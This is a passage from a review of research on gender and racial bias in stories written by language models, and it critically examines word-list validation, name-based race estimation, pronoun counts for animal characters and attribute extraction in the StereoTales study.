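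With all the models combined, agency words were more frequent and communion words less frequent in stories for sons for all 35 countries. The agency difference ranged from almost zero for the Philippines (0.004) to 0.152 for Iran. These figures measure how the models responded to a country's name in an English prompt, not what families there are like.

The pattern also held for all 12 storytellers. The storyteller's gender made little difference to agency and communion, but it did affect sociability. Words for high sociability were about 22 percent less frequent for sons than for daughters when a father told the story, and about 9 percent less frequent when a grandmother told it.

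### Three readers and 50 pairs

Dictionary builders commonly validate their word lists by asking judges to rate a set of texts and checking whether the ratings correlate with the word counts. *Developing and validating the self-transcendent emotion dictionary for text analysis* traces this method to the first tests of LIWC, in which judges rated student essays. Nicolas and Bai ran such a test on 500 obituaries. The correlations between their dictionaries and two human coders were 0.34 for sociability, 0.26 for morality, 0.39 for ability and 0.29 for assertiveness. They warn that they validated the dictionaries for explicit descriptions of people, not for what a text implies.

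Bedtime stories imply a great deal without stating it, so Muthukumarana and colleagues checked the trait dictionaries against human readers. They selected 50 pairs of stories, each pairing a story for a daughter with one for a son from the same model, country and storyteller. Three people read every pair and compared the two stories on five dimensions: agency, communion, ability, work and family. A score of −2 meant that one story had much more of the quality, +2 meant that the other did, and 0 meant that they were about equal. The researchers told the readers to consider what the characters did and the overall message, and not to go by individual keywords.

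The researchers first had to find out whether the readers agreed with one another, since a dictionary can't match readers who see different things. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement among the readers with the disagreement one would expect if their scores were shuffled at random:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The version used here gives more weight to a disagreement between −2 and +2 than to one between 0 and +1. For agency, communion, ability and family, alpha was between 0.76 and 0.80, so the readers disagreed about a fifth to a quarter as much as they would have by chance.

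That is good agreement for a literary judgement, but all three readers were between 18 and 25, had engineering backgrounds and spoke Sinhala as their first language. Readers from elsewhere, or parents, might have seen the stories differently. The published protocol also doesn't state whether the readers knew which story was for the son. If they knew or could guess, their agreement may partly reflect shared expectations about stories for boys.

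### How well the dictionaries matched

The researchers took the median of the three readers' scores for each pair of stories and used Spearman's rank correlation to compare these medians with the differences in word rates between the paired stories. The correlation is 1 if the readers and the dictionary rank the 50 pairs in the same order and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated.

An example makes the results easier to judge. Pick two of the 50 pairs at random, and ask in which of them the son's story leans further towards communion compared with the daughter's. The last column of the table estimates how often the readers and the dictionary would give the same answer, where 50 percent is no better than tossing a coin. (The estimates assume bell-shaped scores without ties.)

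| Dimension | Correlation with readers | Same answer |
|---|---|---|
| Communion | 0.67 | 74% |
| Agency | 0.25 | 58% |
| Family | 0.12 | 54% |
| Ability | 0.04 | 51% |

Only the communion dictionary clearly passed the check against human readers. The 95 percent confidence interval for its correlation runs from 0.47 to 0.81. The 50 pairs came from 37 conditions, so some were not fully independent, but the correlation was still 0.60 when the researchers kept one pair per condition.

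The other three intervals include zero. With 50 pairs, a standard approximation puts the true correlation between 0 and 0.5 for agency, between −0.2 and 0.3 for ability, and between −0.2 and 0.4 for family. The agency dictionary might be useless on these stories or moderately good. The ability dictionary is very unlikely to be better than poor, even though ability had the highest correlation of the four traits in the obituaries. An obituary lists a person's honours and offices outright, while a bedtime story is more likely to show ability through action, such as a child working out how to cross a river.

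The combined score correlated at 0.49 with the readers' agency scores minus their communion scores. Communion probably accounts for most of this correlation, because the agency counts alone matched the readers' scores only weakly.

### Why communion did better

One reason may be that the stories are short. A typical story contained about nine communion words, six agency words, four high-ability words and one family word. With so few words, a difference of one or two is mostly chance, which could explain the family result even if the list has no faults.

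Another likely reason is that writers express the two dimensions differently. A bedtime story with a moral tends to name kindness and sharing, so a word count can detect them. Agency depends more on what characters do. Pietraszkiewicz and Formanowicz (2023), in *Verbs are associated with agency*, found that people rate verbs as more agentic than nouns, and that texts with more verbs also contain more agentic words but not more communal ones. A girl who unties a boat, rows across a lake at night and hauls her brother out of the water shows plenty of agency, but a dictionary would need an enormous number of words like *untie*, *row* and *haul* to detect agency of this kind.

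Researchers who code agency by hand use different criteria. *Agency and Communion in Brief Entire Life Narratives Across the Life Span* used a coding manual in which one form of agency is that the protagonist "strives successfully to master, control, enlarge, or perfect the self". The coders had to recognise a goal, and the study added separate codes for goals the person failed to reach. The readers of the bedtime stories had a similar task, since their criteria for agency included initiative, independent decisions and influence over events, which all depend on the plot.

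### The eight career words

Words on the career list were 112 percent more common in stories for sons than in stories for daughters. This is the most dramatic figure in the study and the least trustworthy, because the eight words occurred only 320 times in all 62,711 stories, roughly 100 times in stories for daughters and 220 times in stories for sons. Three models never used any of them. The confidence interval for the increase runs from 65 to 174 percent, so it is fairly certain that the words are more common in stories for sons, but they appear in only about one story in 200.

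The software found only two career words in the 100 stories given to the readers. Almost every pair had a difference of zero, so there was nothing to correlate with the readers' scores. The researchers would have needed about 10,000 stories to collect even 50 matches.

The readers did find work in some of the stories. They were able to compare it in 13 pairs, and there they agreed with one another better than on any other dimension, with an alpha of 0.85. The list consists of words for office life, and people in bedtime stories are more likely to be potters, fishermen or astronauts. A longer list of occupations would have found many of them. (Other researchers have extracted the attributes of protagonists in children's stories directly.)

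### An AI model as judge

If an AI model could reproduce the readers' judgements, researchers could use it on all 62,711 stories instead of dictionaries. Muthukumarana and colleagues gave the same 50 pairs and the same criteria to an OpenAI model, which they call GPT Astra-6, and compared its scores with the readers' median scores.

The agreement was weak, with weighted kappas of 0.18 to 0.36 across agency, communion, ability and family. Like alpha, kappa is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. The weighted version counts small disagreements less than large ones.

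Kappa is a stricter test than the rank correlation used for the dictionaries, because it falls when the model and the readers use the scale differently, even if they put the pairs in the same order. For example, if the readers give a third of the pairs −1, a third 0 and a third +1, and the model gives those same groups −2, 0 and +2, the rank correlation is 1 but kappa is only 0.57. The published figures therefore aren't enough to tell whether the model did better or worse than the communion dictionary. That would require a rank correlation between the model's scores and the readers'.

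Given this result, nobody should replace the readers with this model and assume that the scores mean the same thing. The model wasn't necessarily wrong, though, since the readers it was compared with were three young engineers.

### A change in vocabulary or in the characters

The abstract of *Once Upon a Bias* describes stories for sons as having higher agency and lower communion. The results section presents the figures mainly as differences in language rather than measurements of what the protagonists do, and the evidence supports this more careful reading.

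The change in vocabulary is well established, because the researchers varied the child's gender while keeping the rest of the prompt the same, and found the same overall direction for every country and every storyteller. Doubts about what the agency words mean don't affect the finding that models use more of them for sons.

The agency dictionary could match poorly on single stories and still be right about the average over 30,000, because random errors tend to cancel out. This works only if the errors are the same, on average, in stories for daughters and for sons. For example, the models might put more strong storms and powerful rivers into stories for sons. If the dictionary lists "strong" and "powerful", those stories would score higher for agency even if the children in them behaved exactly like the children in stories for daughters. Adding more stories would not remove this error.

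The counts cover every character, so even if the extra agency words describe people, they may not describe the hero. The readers also considered all the relevant characters, so this doesn't explain why they disagreed with the dictionaries, but it does mean that neither measured the hero separately.

A story written for a daughter may have a boy as its hero, and the researchers didn't sort the stories by the hero's gender. If models usually give sons a male hero and describe male characters as more agentic, that alone could produce the difference. Or models might write more adventurous stories for sons whoever the hero is. To separate these explanations, someone would need to set the listener's and the hero's gender independently, so that some daughters get stories about boys and some sons get stories about girls.

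The readers' scores could provide a more direct answer. If models do give sons stories with more active characters, the readers should have scored the sons' stories higher for agency on average. The paper reports how well the readers agreed and how closely their scores followed the word counts, but not that average.

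## Counting which characters appear and in what roles

A word list can score only the characters who appear in a story. If a model writes a thousand stories about students and none of the students is Native American, a search for stereotyped descriptions of Native American students finds nothing. Researchers use the term omission for a group's absence or rarity among the characters. Word lists can also miss patterns in characters' roles. When a star student tutors a struggling classmate, the story may call the classmate determined and grateful, and a word list will give her a good score. A reader has to compare many such stories to notice how often the struggling classmate is called Maria.

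Researchers find patterns like this by recording who the characters are and what part they play. Shieh, Vassel and colleagues did this for 500,000 stories in *Language Models Generate Widespread Intersectional Biases in Narratives*. An earlier version of the study was titled *Laissez-Faire Harms* (2024), the researchers' name for harms that arise when a model is free to fill in a story. They collected the stories between August and November 2023 from ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2. Companies have long since replaced all five models, so the results show how the models of 2023 cast their characters.

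### Prompts that leave the casting open

Unlike Cheng and colleagues, who named a race and gender in every prompt, Shieh and colleagues named neither, because people often leave them out when they ask for a story. They wrote 50 scenarios: 15 about school subjects, 15 about jobs and 20 about partners, friends or siblings.

Each scenario has two versions. One describes a success or an equal relationship, such as an American student who excels in science class. The other adds someone who depends on the first character, as when an American star student mentors a struggling student. The researchers call the helper "dominant" and the person who needs help "subordinate". Each model wrote 1,000 stories of up to 100 words for each of the 100 prompts.

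### Extracting names and genders

The researchers had GPT-3.5 list the name of each character in every story, along with all the words that referred to the character, such as "she", "Mr" or "girlfriend". A second program deleted any name or word that did not occur in the story.

The researchers labelled 4,600 stories by hand to measure the errors. At first GPT-3.5 found only 80.4 percent of the gender references, partly because "they" can mean one person or several. After the researchers trained it further on 150 hand-labelled stories, concentrating on the kinds it had got wrong, it found 97.0 percent of the gender references and 99.3 percent of the names.

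The researchers used a short word list to infer each character's gender from the references to them. "She" and "wife" indicated a woman, "he" and "husband" a man, and "they" and "Mx" a non-binary person. If a character's words indicated more than one gender, the researchers recorded the gender as unsure. Gender is easier to detect with a word list than power is, because "she" nearly always refers to someone female. The list can't identify transgender characters, because they may use any of these pronouns.

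### Estimating race from a first name

The stories seldom stated anyone's race, so the researchers estimated it from first names. They used Florida's voter registration records, which give the name and self-reported race of 27.4 million people. In these records, 83.1 percent of voters named Sarah were White, and 72.3 percent of those named Maria were Hispanic or Latino. The records have no separate categories for Middle Eastern and North African people or for Pacific Islanders, so for these groups the researchers used the countries of origin of people with Wikipedia biographies.

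They did not place each character in the likeliest group. Instead, a character named Sarah counts as 0.831 of a White character, and the remaining 0.169 goes to other groups. The White share of a set of characters is therefore an average over their names:

p(White) = (1/n) × Σ (White share of the people who have each character's name)

Suppose a model writes about four people called Sarah, John, Emily and Alex. These names are 83.1, 88.0, 82.1 and 47.5 percent White, which averages 75.2 percent. The representation ratio divides that figure by the group's share of the American population, which the census puts at 58.9 percent for White people:

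R(representation) = 75.2 / 58.9 = 1.28

The White share of characters would then be 28 percent higher than the White share of the United States population. A ratio of 0.5 would mean that a group's share of characters is half its share of the population.

The subordination ratio compares the two roles:

R(subordination) = group's share of subordinate characters / group's share of dominant characters

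The five models wrote 75,000 stories in which a star student mentors a struggling one. They gave the name Maria to 13,580 struggling students and 364 star students. If both students had names in every story, Maria was the name of 18.1 percent of struggling students and 0.5 percent of star students, a ratio of about 37. The models gave the name Sarah to 5,939 struggling students and 10,925 star students, a ratio of 0.54. The calculation for a whole racial group is the same but uses the fractional counts.

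### Who was missing

The researchers measured omission using only the stories without a dependent character. White characters made up 71.0 to 84.1 percent of the total, depending on the model and the setting. The table gives the median of the five models' representation ratios.

| Group | School | Work | Relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1.25 | 1.34 | 1.27 |
| Black | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
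| Hispanic or Latino | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| Pacific Islander | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Asian | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Middle Eastern or North African | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.26 |

Women were slightly more common in the stories than in the population, with a ratio of 1.07, but the models differed widely. About 97 percent of Llama 2's successful students were female, compared with about a third of ChatGPT 4's. Non-binary people made up less than 0.5 percent of characters in every model's stories except ChatGPT 3.5's, where they were 3.9 percent in the school stories and about 1.6 percent in the work stories.

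Fewer than 3 percent of the romantic couples were anything other than a man and a woman. The ratios for couples range from 0.28 for two women to 0.04 for two non-binary partners, but the population figures behind them are rough. The researchers divided the survey respondents who described their sexual orientation as "something else" equally among the three kinds of couple with a non-binary partner. That question was about orientation, so the answers don't show how many couples include a non-binary person.

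The ratio for American Indians and Alaska Natives would come out low almost regardless of whom the models wrote about, because few of the names in the stories are distinctively American Indian. A Navajo character called Sarah, for example, would count as 83.1 percent White. This may explain why the ratio stayed between 0.24 and 0.34 for every model in every setting.

The researchers also searched the stories for explicit identity terms, which gives better evidence. In 500,000 stories, they found "Native American" in 109, "Inuit" in 13, "Navajo" in 8 and "Pacific Islander" in none. "Gay" described people in 9 stories, "transgender" in 3 and "lesbian" in none. These numbers are tiny even for 100-word stories, which have little room for anyone's background. *We Don’t Talk About That* (Devinney, Björklund and Björklund, 2024) found a similar tendency in Swedish and English narratives, where models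 often treated dominant identities as the default.

### Who needed help

Adding a dependent character brought many more minority names into the stories, mostly in the dependent role. The counts below combine all five models and all three settings.

| Name | Most common group | No dependent character | Dominant | Subordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarah | White | 33,943 | 29,819 | 18,695 |
| John | White | 33,111 | 32,463 | 9,890 |
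| Maria | Latino | 1,575 | 2,258 | 20,106 |
| Juan | Latino | 16 | 127 | 3,364 |
| Priya | Asian | 1 | 52 | 521 |
| Jamal | Black | 13 | 51 | 401 |
| Ahmed | Middle Eastern | 0 | 0 | 216 |
| Amari | Black | 176 | 1,251 | 3 |

Amari is the main exception, and almost all of the Amaris were star students in PaLM 2's stories. One model's frequent use of a single name can change the result for a whole racial group.

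The ratios also varied by gender and setting. Asian women had a median subordination ratio of 0.45 at school, meaning they were more often the star student, but 3.75 at work. Asian men had a ratio of 7.70 at school and 0.86 at work, though the work figure could easily be due to chance. In all five models, White women were dominant at school and White men were dominant at work.

Because names like Sarah and John have an outsized effect on these ratios, the researchers recalculated them using only the more distinctive names. They set a minimum racial share for names, raised it step by step from 1 to 100 percent, and took the median of the resulting ratios. Asian, Black, Latino and Middle Eastern characters were more often subordinate than dominant in 104 of 120 combinations of model, setting, race and gender, compared with 1 of 30 for White characters.

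The most extreme result was for Latino men in Claude 2.0's school stories, who were 1,308.6 times more likely to be the struggling student than the star. The study's abstract says that the models were "hundreds to thousands of times" more likely to omit or subordinate minority characters. The finding that the models subordinated these characters more often is solid, but ratios this large depend on a few cases. Across all its stories, Claude 2.0 gave the name Juan to 1,380 subordinate characters and one dominant character. A second dominant Juan would have halved that ratio. "Hundreds to thousands of times" also doesn't fit racial omission, since even a ratio of 0.22 means that a group was underrepresented by a factor of between four and five.

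The wording of the prompts may have contributed to the pattern. They describe the dominant character as American but don't give the other character's nationality. A request for a story about "an American software developer who mentors a new employee" could suggest that the new employee comes from somewhere else, and in one of PaLM 2's replies she is Indian. This could explain some of the characters named Priya, Ahmed and Maria, but it is less convincing for Jamal, a name with no particular link to another country in these stories. Rerunning the prompts with both characters described as American, or neither, would show how much the word mattered.

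### Can a first name stand for a race?

Some names in the study's lists were placed in surprising groups. Rohan, a common Indian name, counts as 60.5 percent Black, perhaps because of Florida's large Caribbean population. Akira, a Japanese name, counts as 61.5 percent Black. Liz counts as 79.9 percent Latino, although Elizabeth is 75.5 percent White. Voter records contain formal names, so an Elizabeth who goes by Liz is registered as Elizabeth.

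Some of these errors work against the researchers' conclusions. All 27 of the Rohans listed for ChatGPT 4 and Llama 2 were subordinate, so the mistake moves subordinate characters from the Asian group to the Black one. Llama 2's Liz appeared 419 times in stories without a dependent character, which makes Latinos look less neglected than they were. Claude 2.0 had 135 dominant characters called Jones, which the study treats as a 60 percent Black first name. In most cases Jones was probably a surname, as in "Dr Jones", and counting it as a first name makes Claude's Black characters look more powerful.

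The fractional method also blurs the results. If a model called every character John, the study would still report that 12 percent of them were not White, though a reader would probably imagine a much less varied cast. On the other hand, many Black Americans have names like John, and a story that clearly describes a Black doctor called James would still add mostly to the White total. For Black characters especially, the ratios measure how models used distinctive names.

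The comparison figures introduce further errors. Florida's voters are 63.9 percent White, so characters named exactly like them would have a White representation ratio of about 1.08 instead of 1. The researchers had no census figure for Middle Eastern and North African people, so they used the group's share of biographies on Wikipedia, about 3.8 percent, although Wikipedia covers the whole world. If the group made up 1 percent of Americans, its lowest ratio in the table would rise from 0.22 to about 0.8, and most of the omission would disappear.

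The subordination ratio avoids this last problem because it compares two roles within the same stories and needs no population figure. Some stories also include details that confirm what a name suggests, such as Maria having just moved from Mexico or Ahmed coming from Cairo. But the study didn't include a survey of which race readers associated with each name. That would be the most direct test, because readers don't use voter records to interpret names.

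### Saviours and foreigners

To find out what happened to these characters, the researchers read stories featuring the most common names and developed definitions of three tropes. The "perpetual foreigner" is a minority character who is never quite seen as American. The "white saviour" rescues people of colour who seem unable to help themselves. The "noble savage" is an Indigenous character portrayed as simple, pure and rooted in the past.

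In one of Claude 2.0's stories, John is the best student in his Spanish class. He notices that Maria, who recently moved from Mexico, is struggling to read and write Spanish, her native language, and he tutors her until she excels. The story says Maria gains confidence, which a word list would count as positive. The stereotype is that a Mexican girl needs an American boy to teach her Spanish.

In a story by ChatGPT 4, Ahmed, a "cantankerous" Egyptian student, struggles with English and engineering until Charlie helps him. In one by Claude 2.0, Jamal loses his job and can't feed his children. Sara, a social worker, finds them food and free meals, and when Jamal thanks her, she replies, "Helping people is my calling." The researchers argue that Jamal's troubles exist to make Sara look noble.

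The prompts required one character to help another, so the rescue plot came from the prompts, while the models supplied the casting and details such as Ahmed's temper. The ratios also count the two roles separately, so they don't show how often a White helper was paired with a minority character. Counting those pairs would test the saviour trope more directly.

Reading the stories also introduces errors. The researchers describe Jamal as a single father, but the story says only that he is a father of three. They treat Charlie as a white saviour, although they estimate that the name is 31 percent White. Two of them coded 24 stories for the three tropes and at first agreed 75 percent of the time. They reached full agreement after discussing the cases and allowing a story to contain several tropes. The test was small, and both coders already knew the material.

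Such interpretations are hard to test. In PaLM 2's stories, Priya appeared 52 times as a star student. The researchers connect both this role and the grateful, subordinate one with the "model minority" stereotype. If both roles fit the same stereotype, the number of Priyas in each role can't be evidence against it.

### Talking animals

Animal characters avoid the problem of names. *Neutrality Bites* tested six more recent models on stories about a bear, bird, cat, dog, mouse, pig or rabbit. Each prompt contained a fragment in which the animal says it must go to a farm, kitchen, river or store, and an instruction to continue the story in up to three sentences. The researchers ran every combination 50 times at each of two or three temperature settings, which produced 23,800 stories.

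The researchers used software to identify which pronouns referred to the animal, then sorted the stories by whether the animal was masculine, feminine, neutral ("it" or "they"), or referred to only by repeating its name. Masculine animals appeared in 40.6 percent of the stories and feminine ones in 2.2 percent (513 stories). More than half of the feminine animals were cats. Only 8 of the 3,400 stories about bears had a female bear.

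Even 2.2 percent may be slightly too high. In a hand-checked sample, a fifth of the stories that the software labelled feminine were not. If the same was true of the rest, the real figure would be about 1.7 percent.

The last column of the table leaves out the neutral stories and gives the feminine share of the animals that had a gender.

| Author | Neutral or name only | Masculine | Feminine | Feminine share of gendered animals |
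|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo3 | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 22% |
| Mistral Medium | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 3% |
| Human survey | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% | 25% |

GPT-5.1 wrote far more masculine animals than GPT-4o, an older model from the same company. Claude was the only model to write at least one feminine version of each of the seven animals. Temperature made little difference.

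The human figures come from 1,327 readers of *The Pudding*, a data journalism site, who completed almost the same fragment. They aren't a random sample of the public, and they saw only the river version. *Neutrality Bites* reports that the models were six times less likely than people to write a feminine animal, but this compares people's river stories with the models' stories in all four settings. In the river stories alone, the models wrote a feminine animal 2.8 percent of the time, which makes the difference a little under fivefold. They also wrote fewer masculine animals than people did in those stories, 31.6 percent against 39.8 percent.

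### Whether neutrality is to blame

The researchers argue that if stories call some bears "it" and make nearly all the others male, girls still hardly ever see a female bear, even though the neutral pronoun looks fair. They suspect that developers encourage neutral language to reduce bias, and they worry that this hides the imbalance or even makes it worse. They want models to distribute genders more evenly and include some ambiguous characters.

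The evidence supports the claim that neutral language can hide an imbalance, but it is doubtful that neutral language makes the imbalance worse. OLMo3, the most neutral model, had by far the most balanced split among its gendered animals, while GPT-5.1, the least neutral, had one of the least balanced. Models that use neutral language less often have more masculine animals, but feminine animals stay below 4 percent in every model. "It" therefore seems mainly to replace "he". If so, a developer who only discouraged "it" would get more male animals and hardly any more female ones.

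Six models are too few to settle the matter, and nobody outside the companies knows why they write this way. The researchers chose animals partly because they expected developers not to have adjusted models for such stories. Their suspicion could still be right if training intended for human characters carried over to animals. The case against neutrality also depends partly on how children imagine a bear called "it", which the researchers didn't test. Neutral stories add to the imbalance if children picture the bear as male, but they are less of a problem than they seem from the pronouns if girls are happy to picture a female one.

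### Starting from a job or a trait

Stories about people with jobs can instead have more female than male main characters. Spillner, in *Unexpected Gender Stereotypes in AI-generated Stories* (2024), asked GPT-3.5 for stories about a day in the life of people in 66 occupations, half of which people associate with men and half with women. The main character was female in 66 percent of the stories, and in 97 percent of those about doctors.

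The reversal applied to only some of the occupations that people associate with men. Astronauts, lawyers and research scientists were mostly women, but butchers, carpenters and bartenders remained mostly men. In nearly all the occupations that people associate with women, such as hairdresser and nanny, GPT-3.5 wrote no men. Spillner suggests that training based on human feedback may have overcorrected the best-known stereotypes, such as the male doctor, but could not check this because OpenAI had not released details of the training.

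*Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes* started from traits instead. Its dataset, StereoBias-Stories, contains 148,082 simple stories for small children, written by five OpenAI and DeepSeek models. Some prompts asked for one or more traits, such as "caring" or "aggressive". The researchers used a list of 14,255 gendered words and names to calculate the shares of each story's gender references that were male and female.

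In stories with one trait, the average was 61 percent male and 39 percent female. For four of the five models, traits that psychologists link with women moved the balance towards women, and traits linked with men moved it towards men, compared with stories that had no assigned trait. Those stories are a poor baseline because their prompt, unlike the prompts with traits, did not ask for a story about humans. A model may well write about animals instead, and *Neutrality Bites* suggests that most gendered animals would be male. Comparing masculine traits with feminine ones avoids this problem. For GPT-4o, the difference between male and female references was 0.30 higher with masculine traits than with feminine ones.

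The researchers acknowledge that the count also doesn't show who does what to whom. If a story about aggression contains a man and a woman, the share of male and female words is the same whether he attacks her or she attacks him.

### When the numbers look balanced

Counting characters by gender alone can miss stereotyped roles. If a model wrote 50 stories about male surgeons and 50 about female nurses, the numbers of men and women would be equal. In Spillner's results, most of the characters were women, but the carpenters were still men.

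Counting within each occupation would solve that problem, but it would not show how the stories portray their characters. *Neutrality Bites* cites work by Mickel and colleagues, who found that models described women and men differently even after women became more common in their output. A female doctor may spend her story comforting patients while a male doctor makes the diagnosis, and a female lead may still need someone to rescue her.

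A character can have a dominant role and still be a stereotype. In the stories that Shieh and colleagues collected, the term "Native American" appeared in 19 dominant portrayals and only 8 subordinate ones, which looks unusually good for a minority group. But in 18 of the 19 dominant portrayals, the Native American character teaches a traditional hobby. In one of these, Dale teaches his friend Jon from New York to make dreamcatchers under an ancient oak, with sacred feathers and tales of his ancestors.

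## Extracting character attributes from large story collections

Names and pronouns reveal a character's gender and, roughly, race, but a story may also mention whether the character rents a flat, goes to church or can read. In the StereoTales project, Le Jeune and colleagues used three small language models, rather than a word list, to collect such details from more than 650,000 stories. The models read each story and filled in 19 fields about the main character, and the researchers then looked for entries that occurred together unusually often.

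### One trait fixed, the others left open

Each prompt gives the main character one of 79 traits and one of 36 situations. The traits are the possible values of the form's 19 attributes, such as the six values for religion and the three for gender. The situations include playing golf, arguing with a coworker, applying for food stamps and robbing a grocery store. Each of 23 models wrote one story for every combination of trait and situation in each of ten languages, or 2,844 stories per model in each language.

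The stories are matched. Jewish and Hindu characters face the same 36 situations, so if a model gives them different jobs, the situations can't be the reason.

The prompt also asks for a story of about 200 words that "reveals many details" about the character's background, and suggests 13 kinds of detail, including sexual orientation, politics and housing. This keeps the forms from being left empty, but few people ask for stories this way. When Shieh and colleagues left characters' identities open, they found "gay" used to describe someone in only 9 of 500,000 stories. StereoTales therefore shows which combinations models choose when asked for such details, but gives little evidence of how often readers would meet them in ordinary stories.

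### Filling in the form

The three models that read the stories were GPT-5 nano and two versions of Google's Gemini Flash Lite. An answer counted if at least two of them gave it, and otherwise the field was "unknown". The models were instructed to rely on evidence in the text. For example, a character who reads a book is literate, but a character's age alone doesn't show that he has retired. If a character's circumstances change during the story, the form records what they were at the beginning.

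Le Jeune and colleagues checked the forms for 30 English and French stories by hand. The models' answers matched the human answers on 86.5 percent of entries, were "unknown" on 8.7 percent where a person had found an answer, and differed on 4.8 percent. The models made no mistakes on gender. Their answers for immigration status and for professional field differed from the human reader's in four of the 30 stories (13 percent).

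The check was small and did not cover the other eight languages. Its published results also omit two of the 19 attributes, geographic origin and whether a character is transgender. The omission of geographic origin matters more, because the study's conclusions about language depend heavily on it.

### When a pair counts as over-represented

For each model, the researchers made a table for every pair of attributes. The rows showed the value set by the prompt, and the columns showed the value found in the story. They used Fisher's exact test, which calculates how often chance alone would produce a table at least as lopsided. If the result for the whole table was statistically significant, they tested each cell separately. They also made the tests stricter to account for the large number of comparisons, which Cheng and colleagues did not do when comparing word frequencies.

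A cell also had to show a large enough effect, which they measured by its lift:

lift(a, b) = P(b | a) / P(b)

Lift is the share of characters with trait *a* who also have trait *b*, divided by the share of all characters in the table who have *b*. The researchers required a lift of at least 2. The counts below are invented.

| Gender in the prompt | Stories | Characters working in the arts | Share | Lift |
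|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 360 | 12 | 3.3% | 0.13 |
| Woman | 360 | 60 | 16.7% | 0.63 |
| Non-binary | 360 | 216 | 60.0% | 2.25 |
| All | 1,080 | 288 | 26.7% | |

The test would detect that the model associates non-binary people with the arts, but would miss that women work in the arts five times as often as men, because the non-binary characters raise the average and push the women's lift below 1.

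The cut-off also misses stereotypes about common traits. If 60 percent of all characters were women, even a model that made every nurse a woman would reach a lift of only 1.67.

### The pairs that turned up

Across all models, the researchers found 1,580 different pairs. They classified about 15 percent of these as harmful, based on a human panel's ratings. Every model produced harmful pairs, from 20 for MiniMax M2.5 to 45 for Gemini 3 Flash. The table gives examples, with the panel's majority opinion on whether the pattern is common in real life.

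| Trait in the prompt | Trait the models added | Models (of 23) | Common in real life? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-binary | Works in the arts | 23 | Yes |
| Non-binary | Bisexual | 10 | Yes |
| Woman | Administrative or support job | 3 | Yes |
| Jewish | Works in business, finance or law | 9 | No |
| Works in business, finance or law | Jewish | 12 | No |
| Low income | Immigrant | 6 | Yes |
| Low income | From sub-Saharan Africa | 3 | Yes |
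| From Oceania | Basic education | 4 | No |

The paper's main text gives 12 models for the fourth row, but its detailed table gives 9. The two rows about Jewish characters are separate findings, because a model can make many financiers Jewish without giving many Jewish characters jobs in finance.

The prompt invites the model to mention ethnicity, but the form has no field for race or ethnicity, only for region of origin, so a Black American and a White American are both recorded as North American. StereoTales therefore can't test whether models still write the strong Black woman stereotype that Cheng and colleagues described, however many stories it includes.

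The paper gives both a fifth and a quarter as the share of harmful pairs that appeared in at least half of the models. Le Jeune and colleagues think the models inherited these pairs from similar training data. More capable models, as ranked by a public vote on chatbot quality, had slightly more harmful pairs, with a correlation of 0.48.

In a smaller experiment, the researchers added an instruction to the prompt. Asking for "fairness and objectivity" made no measurable difference. Telling the models not to rely on stereotypes reduced the number of pairs from 393 to 327. Harmful pairs fell from 94 to 81, but chance could explain that drop.

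### Who decided what was harmful

The panel consisted of 247 people living in the United Kingdom, about 90 percent of them White. Each person rated 50 pairs, and each pair received about eight ratings. Raters saw each pair described in one sentence, for instance that characters with little schooling were conservative more often than better-educated ones. They said on a five-point scale whether the association reinforced a harmful stereotype, and separately whether it was common in real life. A pair counted as harmful if its median harm rating was at least 4.

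The raters never saw the stories, and some of their ratings are hard to understand without them. They considered it harmful that city-dwellers were more often childless, but they rated the pairing of young children with homelessness among the least harmful. Perhaps they found the second pairing sad but not stereotypical. Each pair received only eight ratings, so a different group of raters could easily have classified some pairs differently.

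The raters thought that 26 of the 50 pairs with the highest harm ratings were common in real life, including one in which unemployed characters were more often homeless. The instructions told the raters that a true pattern can still reinforce prejudice, but readers would not usually accuse a novelist of this for writing about an unemployed man losing his home. The count of harmful pairs therefore includes some portrayals of poverty that many readers would accept.

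The 23 models then rated the same pairs, and their average ratings had a correlation of 0.64 with the panel's. The panel's averages are imprecise, so by a rough calculation, even a judge who knew the average rating of thousands of such raters could not get much above 0.8, which makes 0.64 better than it looks. Single models did worse than the group, with correlations from 0.46 for Grok 4 to 0.59.

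The models rated stereotypes about gender as slightly more harmful than people did, but rated those about age, religion, immigration, education, employment and income as less harmful, by 0.13 to 0.31 points on a five-point scale. These differences are small, and a panel from another country might have produced different ones. Still, education, employment and income were also among the attributes with the most harmful pairs, so a developer who had a model screen its own stories would get the least help with attributes where harmful pairs were most common.

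### Ten languages

Le Jeune and colleagues analysed each language separately and found that a model typically produced a harmful pair in only a few of the ten languages, and in about half of the cases in no more than two. English stories portrayed Latin American immigrants as less educated. Rural characters who couldn't read appeared almost only in languages that the researchers link to developing countries. French, Italian and Dutch shared many harmful pairs, as did Spanish and Portuguese to a lesser degree.

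A few harmful pairs appeared in all ten languages, including one that linked administrative and support work with women. For this comparison, the researchers dropped the requirement that a pair have a lift of at least 2.

Some of the differences between languages probably come from small samples. Each model wrote only 36 stories per trait in each language. A pair that passes the test in Italian and narrowly misses it in French counts as present in one language and absent from the other. Harmful pairs appeared in fewer languages than benign ones. Sample size would explain this only if the harmful associations were also weaker. Comparing the strength of each association across languages would be more informative than comparing which ones passed.

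The language of a story also affects where its characters come from. In Spanish stories, 67 percent of the characters with a known origin were Latin American and 9 percent were European. In Hindi stories, 84 percent were South Asian. In English stories, 37 percent were Latin American and 33 percent were North American.

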